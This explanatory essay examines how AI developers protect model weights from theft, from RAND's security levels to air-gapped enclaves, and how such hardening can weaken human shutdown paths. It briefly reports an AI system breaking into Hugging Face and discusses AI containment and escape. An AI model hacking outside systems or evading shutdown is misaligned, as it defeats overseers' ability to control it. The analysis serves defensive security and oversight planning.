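# Protecting AI model weights from theft while keeping a reliable human shutdown

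## Model weights, theft and the ways to stop an AI

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learned in training. A large language model can have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them, and anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend heavily to produce these files and keep the most capable ones private. They must prevent thieves from copying the weights, and they must also make sure that people with a legitimate right to stop the model can do so, whether the model itself is causing harm or someone is using it to cause harm. Preventing theft is an information security problem, while reliable shutdown has more in common with emergency shutdown in chemical plants and the control of nuclear weapons. An AI company must do both with the same buildings, machines and staff.

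### What the weights are and where they sit

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model: computing power, training data and years of algorithmic refinement. Estimates cited in the report put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These prices are old, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to use one. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture (the layout of the network). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights file.

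The large size of model weights helps the defender. A trillion parameters at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which take about 27 minutes to copy out of a building at ten gigabits per second, but more than eighteen days if the connection is capped at ten megabits per second. The policy researcher Miles Brundage bases his optimism on this in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Almost nobody, including most researchers at the companies, needs the weights. They need the model's answers, which are tiny by comparison, so a data centre can in principle send out answers while keeping the weights inside. Ideas are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a valuable training technique can leak in a casual conversation, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers.

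The weights of a working model are stored in many places at once. Storage systems hold the master files. Servers load the weights into the memory of AI chips to answer requests, and since one chip holds at most a few hundred gigabytes, a two-terabyte model has to be split across a group of them. A popular service runs many such groups at several sites, partly for capacity and partly so that a fault at one site does not interrupt the service. Backups contain further copies, as do checkpoints, the snapshots that engineers save during training. RAND distinguishes five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and use by another organisation that runs the model on its own premises. A poorly protected copy in any of these settings can undermine strong security in the others.

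A stolen copy runs on the thief's own chips and electricity, with no account that the developer could suspend. The thief can duplicate it and retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer has no technical way to reach it, and police can reach it only if they can find the machines and have jurisdiction over them. RAND knows of one leak, and perhaps a second, that put a leading model of the day beyond recall. RAND's notes cite a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Theft therefore also takes away the developer's power to stop the model, because any later shutdown affects only the copies that the developer still controls.

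### Theft, misuse and sabotage

Theft means copying the weights out of their owner's control. Misuse means doing harm with a model through normal access, such as a customer account, without taking the weights. Sabotage means deliberately damaging the model or the systems around it.

An incident in April 2026 shows why misuse of a model is easier to stop than theft of its weights. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors never had access to the weights, so revoking the key was enough to stop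 them. If they had copied the weights, revoking it would not have prevented them from running the model on their own hardware.

Distillation falls between misuse and theft, because an attacker collects a model's answers through ordinary access and trains another model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused China-based AI companies of doing this to American models in September 2026. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a real improvement on high-risk tasks such as coding and cyber-offence. The owner can cut off the attacker's access during collection, but can no more shut down the finished imitation than a stolen copy of the weights. The imitation may well be weaker than the original, and Brundage expects cases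 in which distillation is not enough and an attacker will still want the original. According to Anthropic's analysis, stricter customer checks and defences against distillation also make the legitimate routes harder to use, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Sabotage gets less attention than theft, but Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) includes both theft and malicious modification of weights in its definition of a critical safety incident. Sabotage can also target the stop path, the chain of people, messages, software and switches that carries out a decision to stop a model. A saboteur can break this chain to prevent a necessary stop, or take it over to stop the model at will.

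The culprit in any of these cases could be an AI system. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes how worry about this grew after an OpenAI system hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### RAND's five levels and where developers stand

RAND's 2024 scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the usual way to rate weight protection. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

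| Level | Attacker the level should withstand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; skilled ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount over 100 times a year |
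| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of targets on which such a state concentrates its resources |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways an attacker could get at weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. The experts then judged how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". The upper levels are best read as informed judgement because there is little public evidence to test them against.

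RAND also excluded the integrity and availability of models from its scope, so a high rating means that the weights are hard to steal but does not indicate whether anyone can halt the model.

Attackers have also changed since the scale was written, though RAND still uses it and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic ideas in 2026. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). Measures that would have kept out a criminal group in 2024 may no longer do so when the same group has such tools.

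The latest published assessment of leading developers comes from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which cited security reviews and two people familiar with the matter. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that these sources put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarizes the same report as placing them below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

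That is a fair objection to the exact grade, but it barely changes the main finding. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its current protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and added that no leading developer meets that standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a slightly more favorable assessment, placing the leading companies at roughly SL3 with a few SL4 measures already in use, but nobody places them at SL4. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers" and plans a broad hardening of its systems by July 2027, but declines to guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. Much of the strongest protection does not exist yet, so there is still time to plan shutdown along with it.

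### Grades of stopping

"Shutting down an AI" can mean several different acts. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that one big switch stops all the machines in a factory, but that such a switch for AI is still more aspiration than reality. Suppose, for example, that a developer serves one model from three data centres: one it owns in Ohio, one in Oregon where it rents machines from a cloud company, and one in Norway that a local firm operates. It is also training the model's successor in Ohio, and it keeps a backup of the weights in a vault at a fourth address.

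The mildest measure is to suspend an account. The developer revokes one customer's credentials, and that customer's requests fail at all three sites while everyone else's go through. The customer keeps whatever the model has already written for them, and a determined abuser may return under another name.

Ending user access shuts out all outside customers, but the weights stay in the chips' memory, and the developer's staff and automated agents can keep using the model. This internal use can be the most worrying kind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most capable and dangerous models probably run inside the companies, some without safeguards and some with access to the systems that train and run other models.

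Engineers stop inference, the work of producing answers with a trained model, by ending the processes that run the model for both insiders and outsiders. This is shutdown in the proper sense, a halt to the model's computation, and it has to succeed in Ohio, Oregon and Norway. If the command doesn't reach Norway, the model keeps running there, and load-balancing software may send Norway the traffic that the other sites have dropped. Serving systems also tend to restart failed processes automatically, so engineers must disable the restart too. Afterwards the weights remain in storage, ready to load again. The effects of the model's actions also remain. For example, a program that it started on an outside computer keeps running.

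Halting training is a separate act that ends the run in Ohio but does not affect the served model at any of the three sites. The last checkpoint remains, so the developer can resume training from it. In much current training, the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, so a model in training also takes actions. An order that covers only the public service would not stop it.

Cutting the power does not depend on the software. It erases the chips' memory but not the disks. Data centres have batteries and generators to survive a power failure, so whoever cuts the supply must disconnect those as well, and in Oregon the cloud company's other customers may lose service along with the model. Disconnecting the network is a milder step that isolates the model but leaves it able to compute inside the building. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is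 probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") if the defenders know where the system is running, but he called a worldwide cutoff almost impossible.

Deleting the weights is the only measure on the list that cannot be reversed, which is a good reason to keep it separate from emergency stopping. The developer has to find the files at all three sites, the checkpoints, the backup in the vault and any copy that a customer runs on its own premises. If it misses one, the model can still be run. If the deletion is complete, the developer cannot restart the model, and investigators lose a main piece of evidence about what went wrong. Deletion has no effect on a stolen copy, and after a theft it could even leave the thief with the only working model.

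### Who can reach what

An overseer is a person or body with a legitimate right to stop a model. The table lists the possible overseers in the example and shows what each can reach directly and what depends on someone else.

| Overseer | Direct reach | Depends on others for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Accounts, serving software and training runs everywhere; machines and power in Ohio | Power and machines in Oregon and Norway |
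| Cloud company or site operator | Power, network and machines in its own building | The other sites; knowledge of what the model is doing |
| Electricity or network supplier | The lines into a site | Batteries and generators inside |
| Chip maker | Usually nothing after the sale, unless the chips need a renewable licence | Access to the machines |
| Customer with its own installation | Its own copy | All other copies |
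| Regulator or court | No machine; it can order people and firms in its jurisdiction to act | The act of stopping itself |
| Police or armed forces | Buildings on their own territory, by force if necessary | Advice on what to switch off; sites abroad |

Those with the legal authority to stop a model seldom have physical control of the machines running it. An American judge can order the developer to stop, but carrying out that order in Norway requires the developer's remote commands or Norwegian help. The operator in Oregon could cut the power within minutes, but it ordinarily cannot see what the model is doing and has a contract to keep the machines running. The developer can reach the most machines and has the best information, but it also has the most to lose from a shutdown. Vermeer doubts that companies would use a switch even where building one is easy, because a shutdown would cost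 them money and help their competitors. Nitzberg is concerned about the people who must decide whether to shut a model down, perhaps before they have all the facts.

A security officer would read the same table as a list of risks. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger, and some wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens. A technician who can open a cabinet to disconnect a server may also be able to attach a device to it. Still, a person can cut the electricity without being able to read the weights. How far a design can separate the ability to stop a model from the ability to copy it depends on who must be kept from the weights, who must be able to stop the model, and whether one facility can serve both needs.

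## How protecting weights can weaken shutdown

The argument that weight protection gets in the way of shutdown has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hardening, meaning measures that make a facility or system more difficult to break into, steal from or tamper with, reduces the people, connections and entrances through which anyone can act on the system.
2. Dependable shutdown needs several independent people and routes.
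3. The people and routes that hardening removes are ones that a stop would use.
4. Hardening therefore makes shutdown less dependable.

The first premise mostly describes what security staff do. The second rests on arithmetic. If three routes each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail once in a thousand attempts, while a single remaining route still fails one time in ten. The third premise is more doubtful, because hardening might remove only routes that are useful to thieves. The conclusion also assumes that nobody replaces a lost route and that the surviving routes don't improve, but a hardened route may be more difficult for a saboteur to block.

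Premise 3 held for Facebook on 4 October 2021, when a command during routine maintenance accidentally disconnected the company's data centres from one another and from the internet. Facebook (2021) explained that its normal network access and its separate emergency access were both down, so it had to send engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access, because the company had designed both to resist intruders. The outage lasted from late morning until evening, US Eastern time, according to Communications of the ACM. Facebook still considered the trade-off worthwhile because the security helps every day and such outages should be rare.

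Facebook's engineers wanted to repair a network, which takes more access than switching machines off. But some servers kept running while nobody could reach them, and an AI developer that lost its connection in the same way could be unable to halt a running model remotely. Facebook judged the delay acceptable, but that judgement depends on how much harm a delay does. A model that spent a few more hours breaking into other companies' computers could do more harm than a few hours without social media.

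### Staff, networks and outgoing data

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for protecting weights against the most capable states. It is a first draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from leading AI companies and wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is mainly intended for companies whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such models run inside the company, where outside overseers see little of them.

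The plan puts these models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. It keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines, with each group in a single building.

Cutting the number of people with access protects against theft by insiders and by outsiders who bribe them or steal their passwords. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels and let only the highest, the custodians, enter protected areas without an escort. A custodian must accompany everyone else, including suppliers' technicians. Restricting access weakens shutdown if one list decides both who may handle the weights and who may halt the machines, because each person removed from the list is one fewer who can stop the model. If the company keeps a separate list for halting, it can limit access to the weights without reducing the number of people who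 can stop the model.

The air gap that blocks theft over the internet also blocks a stop command from a manager at home, a cloud company's control room or a regulator's office, so the command would have to start at one of the protected sites. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the link. But the link goes down if either device fails. If each is out of order for nine hours a year, at different times, the link is down for eighteen. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to provide backups for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail. Without backups, a broken encryptor would also hold up a stop command to a distant site.

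However, an attacker on the internet cannot send a forged stop command to an air-gapped network or jam a genuine one. The air gap therefore leaves fewer routes for a stop command but makes those that remain safer from outside interference.

Enclaves also run only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside them. This makes it hard for a thief to run a program that copies the weights, but it also prevents an engineer from improvising a shutdown script when the usual one fails. Someone has to write, test and sign the shutdown software in advance, including versions for emergencies when part of the system no longer responds.

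Limits on outgoing data are the easiest of these measures to reconcile with shutdown. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the rate at which data can leave, making it impractically slow to copy the weights even if nobody noticed the attempt. A stop command travels inward, and a one-kilobyte command would pass in under a millisecond under a cap of ten megabits per second. Under the same cap, confirmations from 100,000 chips, at a hundred bytes each, would take eight seconds to leave.

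The cap can still affect the decision to stop the model. A model that writes a million tokens per second produces about 32 megabits of text per second, more than three times what the cap allows, so an overseer outside the enclave cannot read everything. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing "thinking tokens", the model's written intermediate reasoning, before its answers leave the enclave. That reasoning may contain the first sign that something is wrong, so a developer that uses this option would need to monitor the full text inside the enclave and send out short alerts.

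### Sealed chips

Confidential computing protects weights from the people and software that control the machine around the chip. The chip carries an identity key from the factory. When it starts up, it measures its own firmware (the built-in low-level software), signs the measurement with that key and sends the result to whoever supplies the weights. This procedure is called attestation. If the measurement matches an approved version, the supplier sends the encrypted weights, and the chip decrypts them only inside memory that the host computer cannot read.

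The method blocks theft by a dishonest data centre operator or by a hacker who has taken over the host. If the chips also encrypt the data they exchange, tapping the cables between them yields nothing useful. Current products do not yet do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area in the main processor, and that vendors do not claim that their commercial designs resist physical attack.

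Confidential computing keeps data secret and detects altered software, but it does not guarantee that the computation will continue. An operator who cannot read the chip's memory can still stop sending it work or cut its electricity. Attestation can also help an overseer confirm that a chip is running an approved version of the software, including any stop function that version contains.

Protection against physical tampering has a less predictable effect. Thiergart and colleagues allow for chips that erase sensitive data when they detect tampering, so an emergency crew that forced open a cabinet might trigger the erasure. The affected chips could no longer run the model, but investigators would lose any evidence in the chips' memory.

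### Buildings, locations and power

Guarded buildings block theft by people who can get close to the hardware. Shah and Feldman (2026) report in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that more than 90 percent of public data centres worldwide rent space to several companies, and that short-term local contractors often do the maintenance. A technician with regular access could plant a surveillance device or replace a component with an altered one. To counter this, the SL5 draft includes continuous walls, double-door entrances that admit only authorised people, intrusion alarms and a rule that two custodians must be present.

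These barriers slow down police officers, firefighters or inspectors who arrive to stop a machine, since they are unlikely to have the required clearance. The barriers also keep saboteurs away from the emergency switch. A site can let responders in without admitting everyone by granting entry by role. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from the US standards agency NIST on which the SL5 draft builds, already provides for this and gives duty officers and emergency medical staff as examples. A developer could add a shutdown crew to the roles it admits. It could also put a circuit breaker outside the guarded area, where someone without clearance could use it, though that breaker would then need its own protection.

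Keeping a data centre's location secret makes it harder for spies and attackers to target. The developer still knows where its machines are, but a court, a regulator or the police may not, and so could not send anyone to cut the power. Ordinary commercial discretion can have the same effect, since data centre landlords, as Shah and Feldman write, rarely advertise who their tenants are. A confidential register of sites would let a regulator know where to enforce a shutdown without making the addresses public, but a spy who obtained it would have every address.

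On-site power does much less to prevent theft, though it may reduce a site's dependence on outside lines that an attacker could tamper with or monitor. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, describes attackers who measure a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys. The SL5 draft's countermeasure is power conditioning, which uses equipment to hide the variations in current that reveal these secrets. Power conditioning doesn't interfere with a shutdown, because the electricity still passes through a switch.

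If a site has its own power supply, the electricity company cannot shut it down by cutting power. The operator must then disconnect the site's batteries, some of which may be inside the server racks. According to Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026), batteries in the company's racks let machines save the contents of their memory after the power fails.

### Stopping a machine without reading it

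A person can shut down the machine running a model without access to the model's weights, for example by opening a circuit breaker. A company can therefore let people stop a model even if it would never trust them with a copy. This is the main reply to the claim that protecting weights conflicts with keeping a reliable shutdown. RAND similarly points out that most work with a model does not require flexible access to the full weights, so a company can provide copy-resistant interfaces that let people run the model without extracting it. A stop interface can be even more limited, accepting one instruction and returning a confirmation.

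Meta has shown on a large scale that a company can cut the power to machines without going through their software. In its drills, engineers cause a power fault in an entire region, a group of data centre buildings that share power and network connections, and take no precautions beforehand. They began with regions not yet in service and replicas of working ones, moved on to the newest and smallest working regions, and eventually switched off large regions running storage, AI and data warehouse work. Meta had decided that permanent damage to the buildings' equipment or loss of stored data would be unacceptable in any drill. With enough preparation, an abrupt power cut need not wreck a data centre, which makes it a more credible emergency measure.

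However, Meta ran the drills to help its services survive the loss of a region with as little disruption as possible, not to practice shutting down an AI. A company that achieves this can lose a whole region while its model keeps running in the others and answering requests.

Designers could also restore a remote stop to an air-gapped site with a one-way link, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. NIST lists such hardware as a way to control information flow. An inward link would deliver the stop command without letting the weights out. It could not carry a confirmation back, but an overseer could check the site's electricity meter. Facebook reported that during its 2021 outage, power use at individual data centres dipped by tens of megawatts just because traffic had stopped arriving, so it should be easy to see when a large AI installation halts.

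The SL5 draft prohibits all external network connections, so this link would need an exemption. The receiver would have to accept only the stop instruction, since an attacker could otherwise use the link to send in malicious code. Still, the design shows that a closed network can allow some outside oversight. Premise 3 fails wherever a company can remove access to the weights while keeping a separate way to halt the machines.

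### Where the separation is incomplete

The two powers are hardest to separate in the management network. Servers in AI data centres contain a baseboard management controller, a small processor that works independently of the main operating system. The controller is a valuable part of a stop path because an administrator can use it to switch a server off remotely, even when the operating system has crashed or an intruder controls it.

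*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), explains that the same controller can install firmware and change how the server starts. Researchers have found flaws in such controllers that give attackers full remote access and a way into the host. IAPS lists management networks as one route by which stolen weights could leave a data centre. In this case, a thief would use the same connection as someone trying to shut the server down, as in premise 3.

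*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recommends isolating the management network and giving it the highest level of protection. This helps prevent theft, but it leaves fewer places from which anyone can send the "off" command. A simpler controller that could only cut the power would again separate shutdown from protection against theft.

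Software can also interfere with its own shutdown. When Meta tested the loss of whole regions, the signals used to shut down services also shut down the software coordinating the process, so some services never received their signal and kept running. Meta fixed this by letting the coordinating software ignore shutdown signals related to power. This allows an orderly shutdown of everything else, but operators then need another way to stop the coordinating software. Cutting the power avoids the problem, which is one reason to keep a physical shutdown route alongside the software one.

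Sealed chips make it harder to choose what to stop. Suppose a court orders a cloud company to halt one model in a data hall that it rents to several customers. The company may know which machines each customer uses, but not which of the customer's models is running on them. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centres, in which users want privacy, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators need to protect the data centre from harmful software. Confidential computing helps users and model owners but limits what the operator can see. If the operator cannot identify the right machines, it may have to switch off all of that customer's work or even the whole hall.

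Shutting down more machines costs more, so the people in charge may hesitate longer. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time already complicates decisions about containing a security incident. Attestation could reduce the problem if it covered the model as well as the firmware and if an overseer had a list of the expected measurements. The operator could then identify the machines running the model without seeing the weights. Developers and cloud companies would need to agree on this before an emergency.

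A small cleared staff makes it hard to keep custodians on duty day and night. Having two on duty at a site at all times takes 336 working hours a week, or nine people at forty hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Three sites need 27 people, and probably more than thirty in practice. Some of RAND's experts wanted to restrict access to the low tens of people, and the shift rota alone could use up that number. If the company keeps custodians on call instead, a stop inside the protected area may have to wait for two of them to arrive. A separate stop crew would solve this only if its members could reach a switch without a custodian's escort.

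| Measure | Theft it mainly blocks | Effect on a stop | How to preserve the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer staff with access | Theft by insiders, bribery, stolen passwords | Hinders it if the same list governs stopping | A separate list of people who may stop the model |
| Isolated networks | Theft over the internet | Hinders outside commands; protects internal ones from interference | A staffed stop point at each site; a one-way inward link |
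| Signed software only | Unauthorised copying programs | Hinders improvised stops | Stop software signed and tested in advance |
| Limits on outgoing data | Bulk copying of weights | Leaves it alone, but can hide the reasons for it | Monitoring inside the enclave |
| Confidential computing | Theft by operators or through a hacked host | Leaves a power cut alone; hinders selective stops | Attestation that identifies the model |
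| Guarded buildings | Planted devices, stolen or altered hardware | Hinders outside helpers; protects the switch from saboteurs | Entry by role; a protected breaker outside the guarded area |
| Secret locations | Targeted spying and break-ins | Hinders courts, regulators and police | A confidential register of sites |
| On-site power | Little, apart from some eavesdropping and tampering | Hinders a cut by the electricity company | A switch that also disconnects batteries and generators |

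### Why a stop may depend on weight security

The opposite argument is that a developer should not weaken its protection to make room for rescuers, because its switches do not work on a stolen copy. Thiergart (2025, *Security*) pointed out in a talk on data centre security that a thief can also remove the model's safety training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes strong security and containment as the route to a safe future. On this view, weakening protection gives the developer a little more control over its own copy but raises the chance that someone will create another copy beyond anyone's control.

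The argument is correct about any shutdown meant to end all use of a model, but the developer's own switch can still be useful after a theft. The developer's copy may run on far more chips than a thief can obtain and may have access to the company's internal systems. If that copy is causing harm, halting it ends that harm, whatever the thief does elsewhere.

Hardening can also make it easier to stop the copies that the developer still controls. A complete shutdown has to succeed at every site, so each additional site makes failure more likely. If each site independently carries out the command 99 percent of the time, a shutdown succeeds everywhere about 98 percent of the time with two sites, but only about 90 percent of the time with ten. Under the SL5 draft, each enclave stays in one building, and files too large for the data limit travel between enclaves only on encrypted physical media.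 These rules discourage casual copying and should leave the developer with fewer copies and a clearer record of where they are.

Thiergart does not think any system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but she expects strong containment to give people time by preventing a model from immediately copying itself elsewhere. That time is of limited use if the people inside cannot stop the model.

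The two arguments can both be right, because one is about copies that have escaped and the other is about copies that have not. Neither is a reason to give up weight protection. Together they are a reason to start with measures such as limits on outgoing data, which make theft harder but interfere little with shutdown. If a measure would remove a way to shut the model down, as an air gap does, the developer should build and test a replacement first.

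### Emergency stops in data centre security standards

The clearest requirement for an emergency stop is PE-10, a control in NIST's general catalogue that predates the new standards for AI data centres. Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff* gives its current text. An organisation must be able to shut off power in an emergency, place the switches where authorised staff can reach them and protect them from unauthorised use. The accompanying guidance lists data centres among the facilities the control applies to.

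The US government's FedRAMP programme sets security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use. Its high-security version, quoted in Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*, calls for labelled shutoff switches near more than one exit from the computer area, with covers to prevent accidental use. This arrangement is sensible for people already inside, but it doesn't help someone waiting at the security door.

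The wording of PE-10 has become slightly more restrictive. The previous edition, in Cloudaware's *PE-10 EMERGENCY SHUTOFF*, called for "safe and easy access for personnel", and the current one for "access for authorized personnel". The change may only make explicit what most organisations already did, but it fits the argument that protecting weights conflicts with keeping shutdown reliable. PE-10 also covers only electricity. It contains no procedure for halting one model across several sites and does not settle who has the right to order the halt.

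The SL5 draft has no emergency-stop control of its own. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and states that SL5 also needs most controls from existing high-security baselines. The full version is to build on a US defence baseline that incorporates FedRAMP High, so it would probably include PE-10, the emergency shutoff control. The draft does not yet explain how PE-10's switches would fit with rooms that only custodians may enter unescorted.

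The draft also leaves open whether a shutdown would need two people's approval. Companies choose which commands require dual authorisation, with emphasis on operations that involve protected models, which a company could read as including shutdown. The draft repeats NIST's warning to consider the risk of requiring dual authorisation when public safety depends on an immediate response, but it does not exempt shutdown.

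Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft of July 2026 covers the computing environment of AI data centres but does not mention emergency stops. It leaves buildings, power and cooling, where the physical switches would be, to a separate project. It recommends that a human approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service, but does not discuss whether an emergency halt should wait for approval. Its reliability section recommends systems that recover from faults and continue long training runs. Such recovery could undo a deliberate stop, as could the automatic restarts in serving systems.

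Other work has focused on theft and sabotage. IAPS found no security standard specific to AI data centres and proposed one that would start with current best practice and later address attacks by states. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most common standards were not designed for AI training. It recommends preparing responses to incidents such as weight theft, altered checkpoints and sabotage of training data, but its examples do not include an ordered shutdown. The European standards body ETSI has since published a specification for AI computing platforms. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes it as a framework for protecting models, datasets, training and inference. Shah and Feldman say a January 2025 US rule on where companies could store weights, and with what safeguards, is "effectively dead".

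Developers are working on shutdown separately from weight protection. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The letter came weeks after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to the research programme MATS, the SL5 team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. They would be a good place to measure how long a stop takes when the network is closed, the doors are locked and the nearest custodian is at home.

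## Missed stops and false stops

A country that relies on nuclear deterrence needs weapons that always work when the proper authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told the US Senate that measures which help meet one requirement can compromise the other. He calls this the always/never dilemma. If a president authorises lower commanders in advance to launch, an enemy cannot disable the arsenal with a surprise attack on the capital, but a confused or disobedient commander could start a nuclear war. In an essay on nuclear command, Arceneaux argues that states which delegate this power early in a crisis endanger the stability that keeps disputes from turning nuclear.

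A shutdown switch for an AI model should stop the model whenever an overseer has good reason to use it, and never because of a fault, a mistake or an attack. A missed stop is a failure to shut down when needed, and a false stop is a shutdown that should not have happened. Measures that prevent missed stops can make false stops more likely. If a company gives every shift engineer a stop button, for example, someone can halt the model even when the managers are asleep or out of contact, but more people can also halt it wrongly.

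A single unauthorised nuclear detonation would be a catastrophe, but a company can usually restart a model it has halted by mistake. With a dangerous AI, the worst outcomes would come from failing to shut it down. The designer of a shutdown switch can therefore tolerate far more false activations than a nuclear commander can. How many more depends on how much harm each error does and how often it occurs. Safety engineers have long had to estimate both for chemical plants.

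### How engineers describe the two errors

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI kill switches to the safety instrumented systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. In a typical system, sensors measure something such as pressure, and a controller closes valves when the readings pass a limit. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* (Lundteigen and Rausand) divides the system's failures into missed stops, which engineers call failures on demand, and false stops, which they call spurious trips. The international standard for the process industries, IEC 61511, requires designers to set a maximum rate of spurious trips. According to *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020), engineers often neglect this and concentrate on failures on demand.

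Ye explains the trade-off with two safety valves, one behind the other in a pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow, so an emergency stop fails only if both valves stick. But either valve can also close at the wrong time, so the second valve adds a second source of false stops.

As an illustration, suppose that each valve develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average and that engineers test the valves every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for about six months, so a single valve would fail in about 5 percent of emergencies. Under Ye's formulas, two valves would both fail in only about 0.3 percent, provided their faults are independent. If each valve also closes by mistake once in five years, adding the second valve doubles false stops from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. Designers can instead reduce false stops by requiring two channels to agree before anything closes, but this doubles the chance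 of a failure on demand, according to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*.

Extra valves help less if one event can disable all of them. If a tenth of the hidden faults affect both valves at once, the pair fails in about 0.8 percent of emergencies, and adding more similar valves would never bring that below 0.5 percent. Each additional valve would still add its full share of false stops.

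Better maintenance, such as more frequent testing, can reduce missed stops without causing more false stops. If engineers test a single valve every month instead of every year, its chance of failing in an emergency falls from 5 percent to about 0.4 percent, and it closes by mistake no more often, unless the tests themselves interrupt the flow. Reducing one kind of error increases the other mainly when designers add or remove ways to trigger a stop.

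Testing matters even more because missed stops are harder to notice than false stops. Ye treats most faults that cause spurious trips as self-revealing, since people notice when a plant stops. A stuck valve can stay hidden until the next test or emergency. An AI company would likewise know about every false stop, but might not know that its shutdown switch had been broken for months. Managers who judged the switch only by the complaints it caused would tend to make it harder to trigger.

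### When to trigger a stop

The same trade-off arises in recognising an emergency. Lundteigen and Rausand describe two kinds of false demand. A fire detector may mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, or it may correctly detect a flame from a welder's torch. Similarly, an automatic monitor watching an AI model could mistake a harmless request for an attack, or correctly identify an attack that the company's own testers had staged. A monitor set to react to weaker signs of trouble will catch more real emergencies, but it will also stop the model more often when there is no emergency.

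*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is a plan for responding to dangerous behaviour by released models. It advises designers of monitoring systems to minimise both false positives and false negatives, and it supports using both automatic and manual triggers. An automatic trigger suits failures that develop faster than people can react, and it holds the company to limits it set in advance. A manual trigger lets people act on dangers that the monitor misses, or take time over a decision that needs care.

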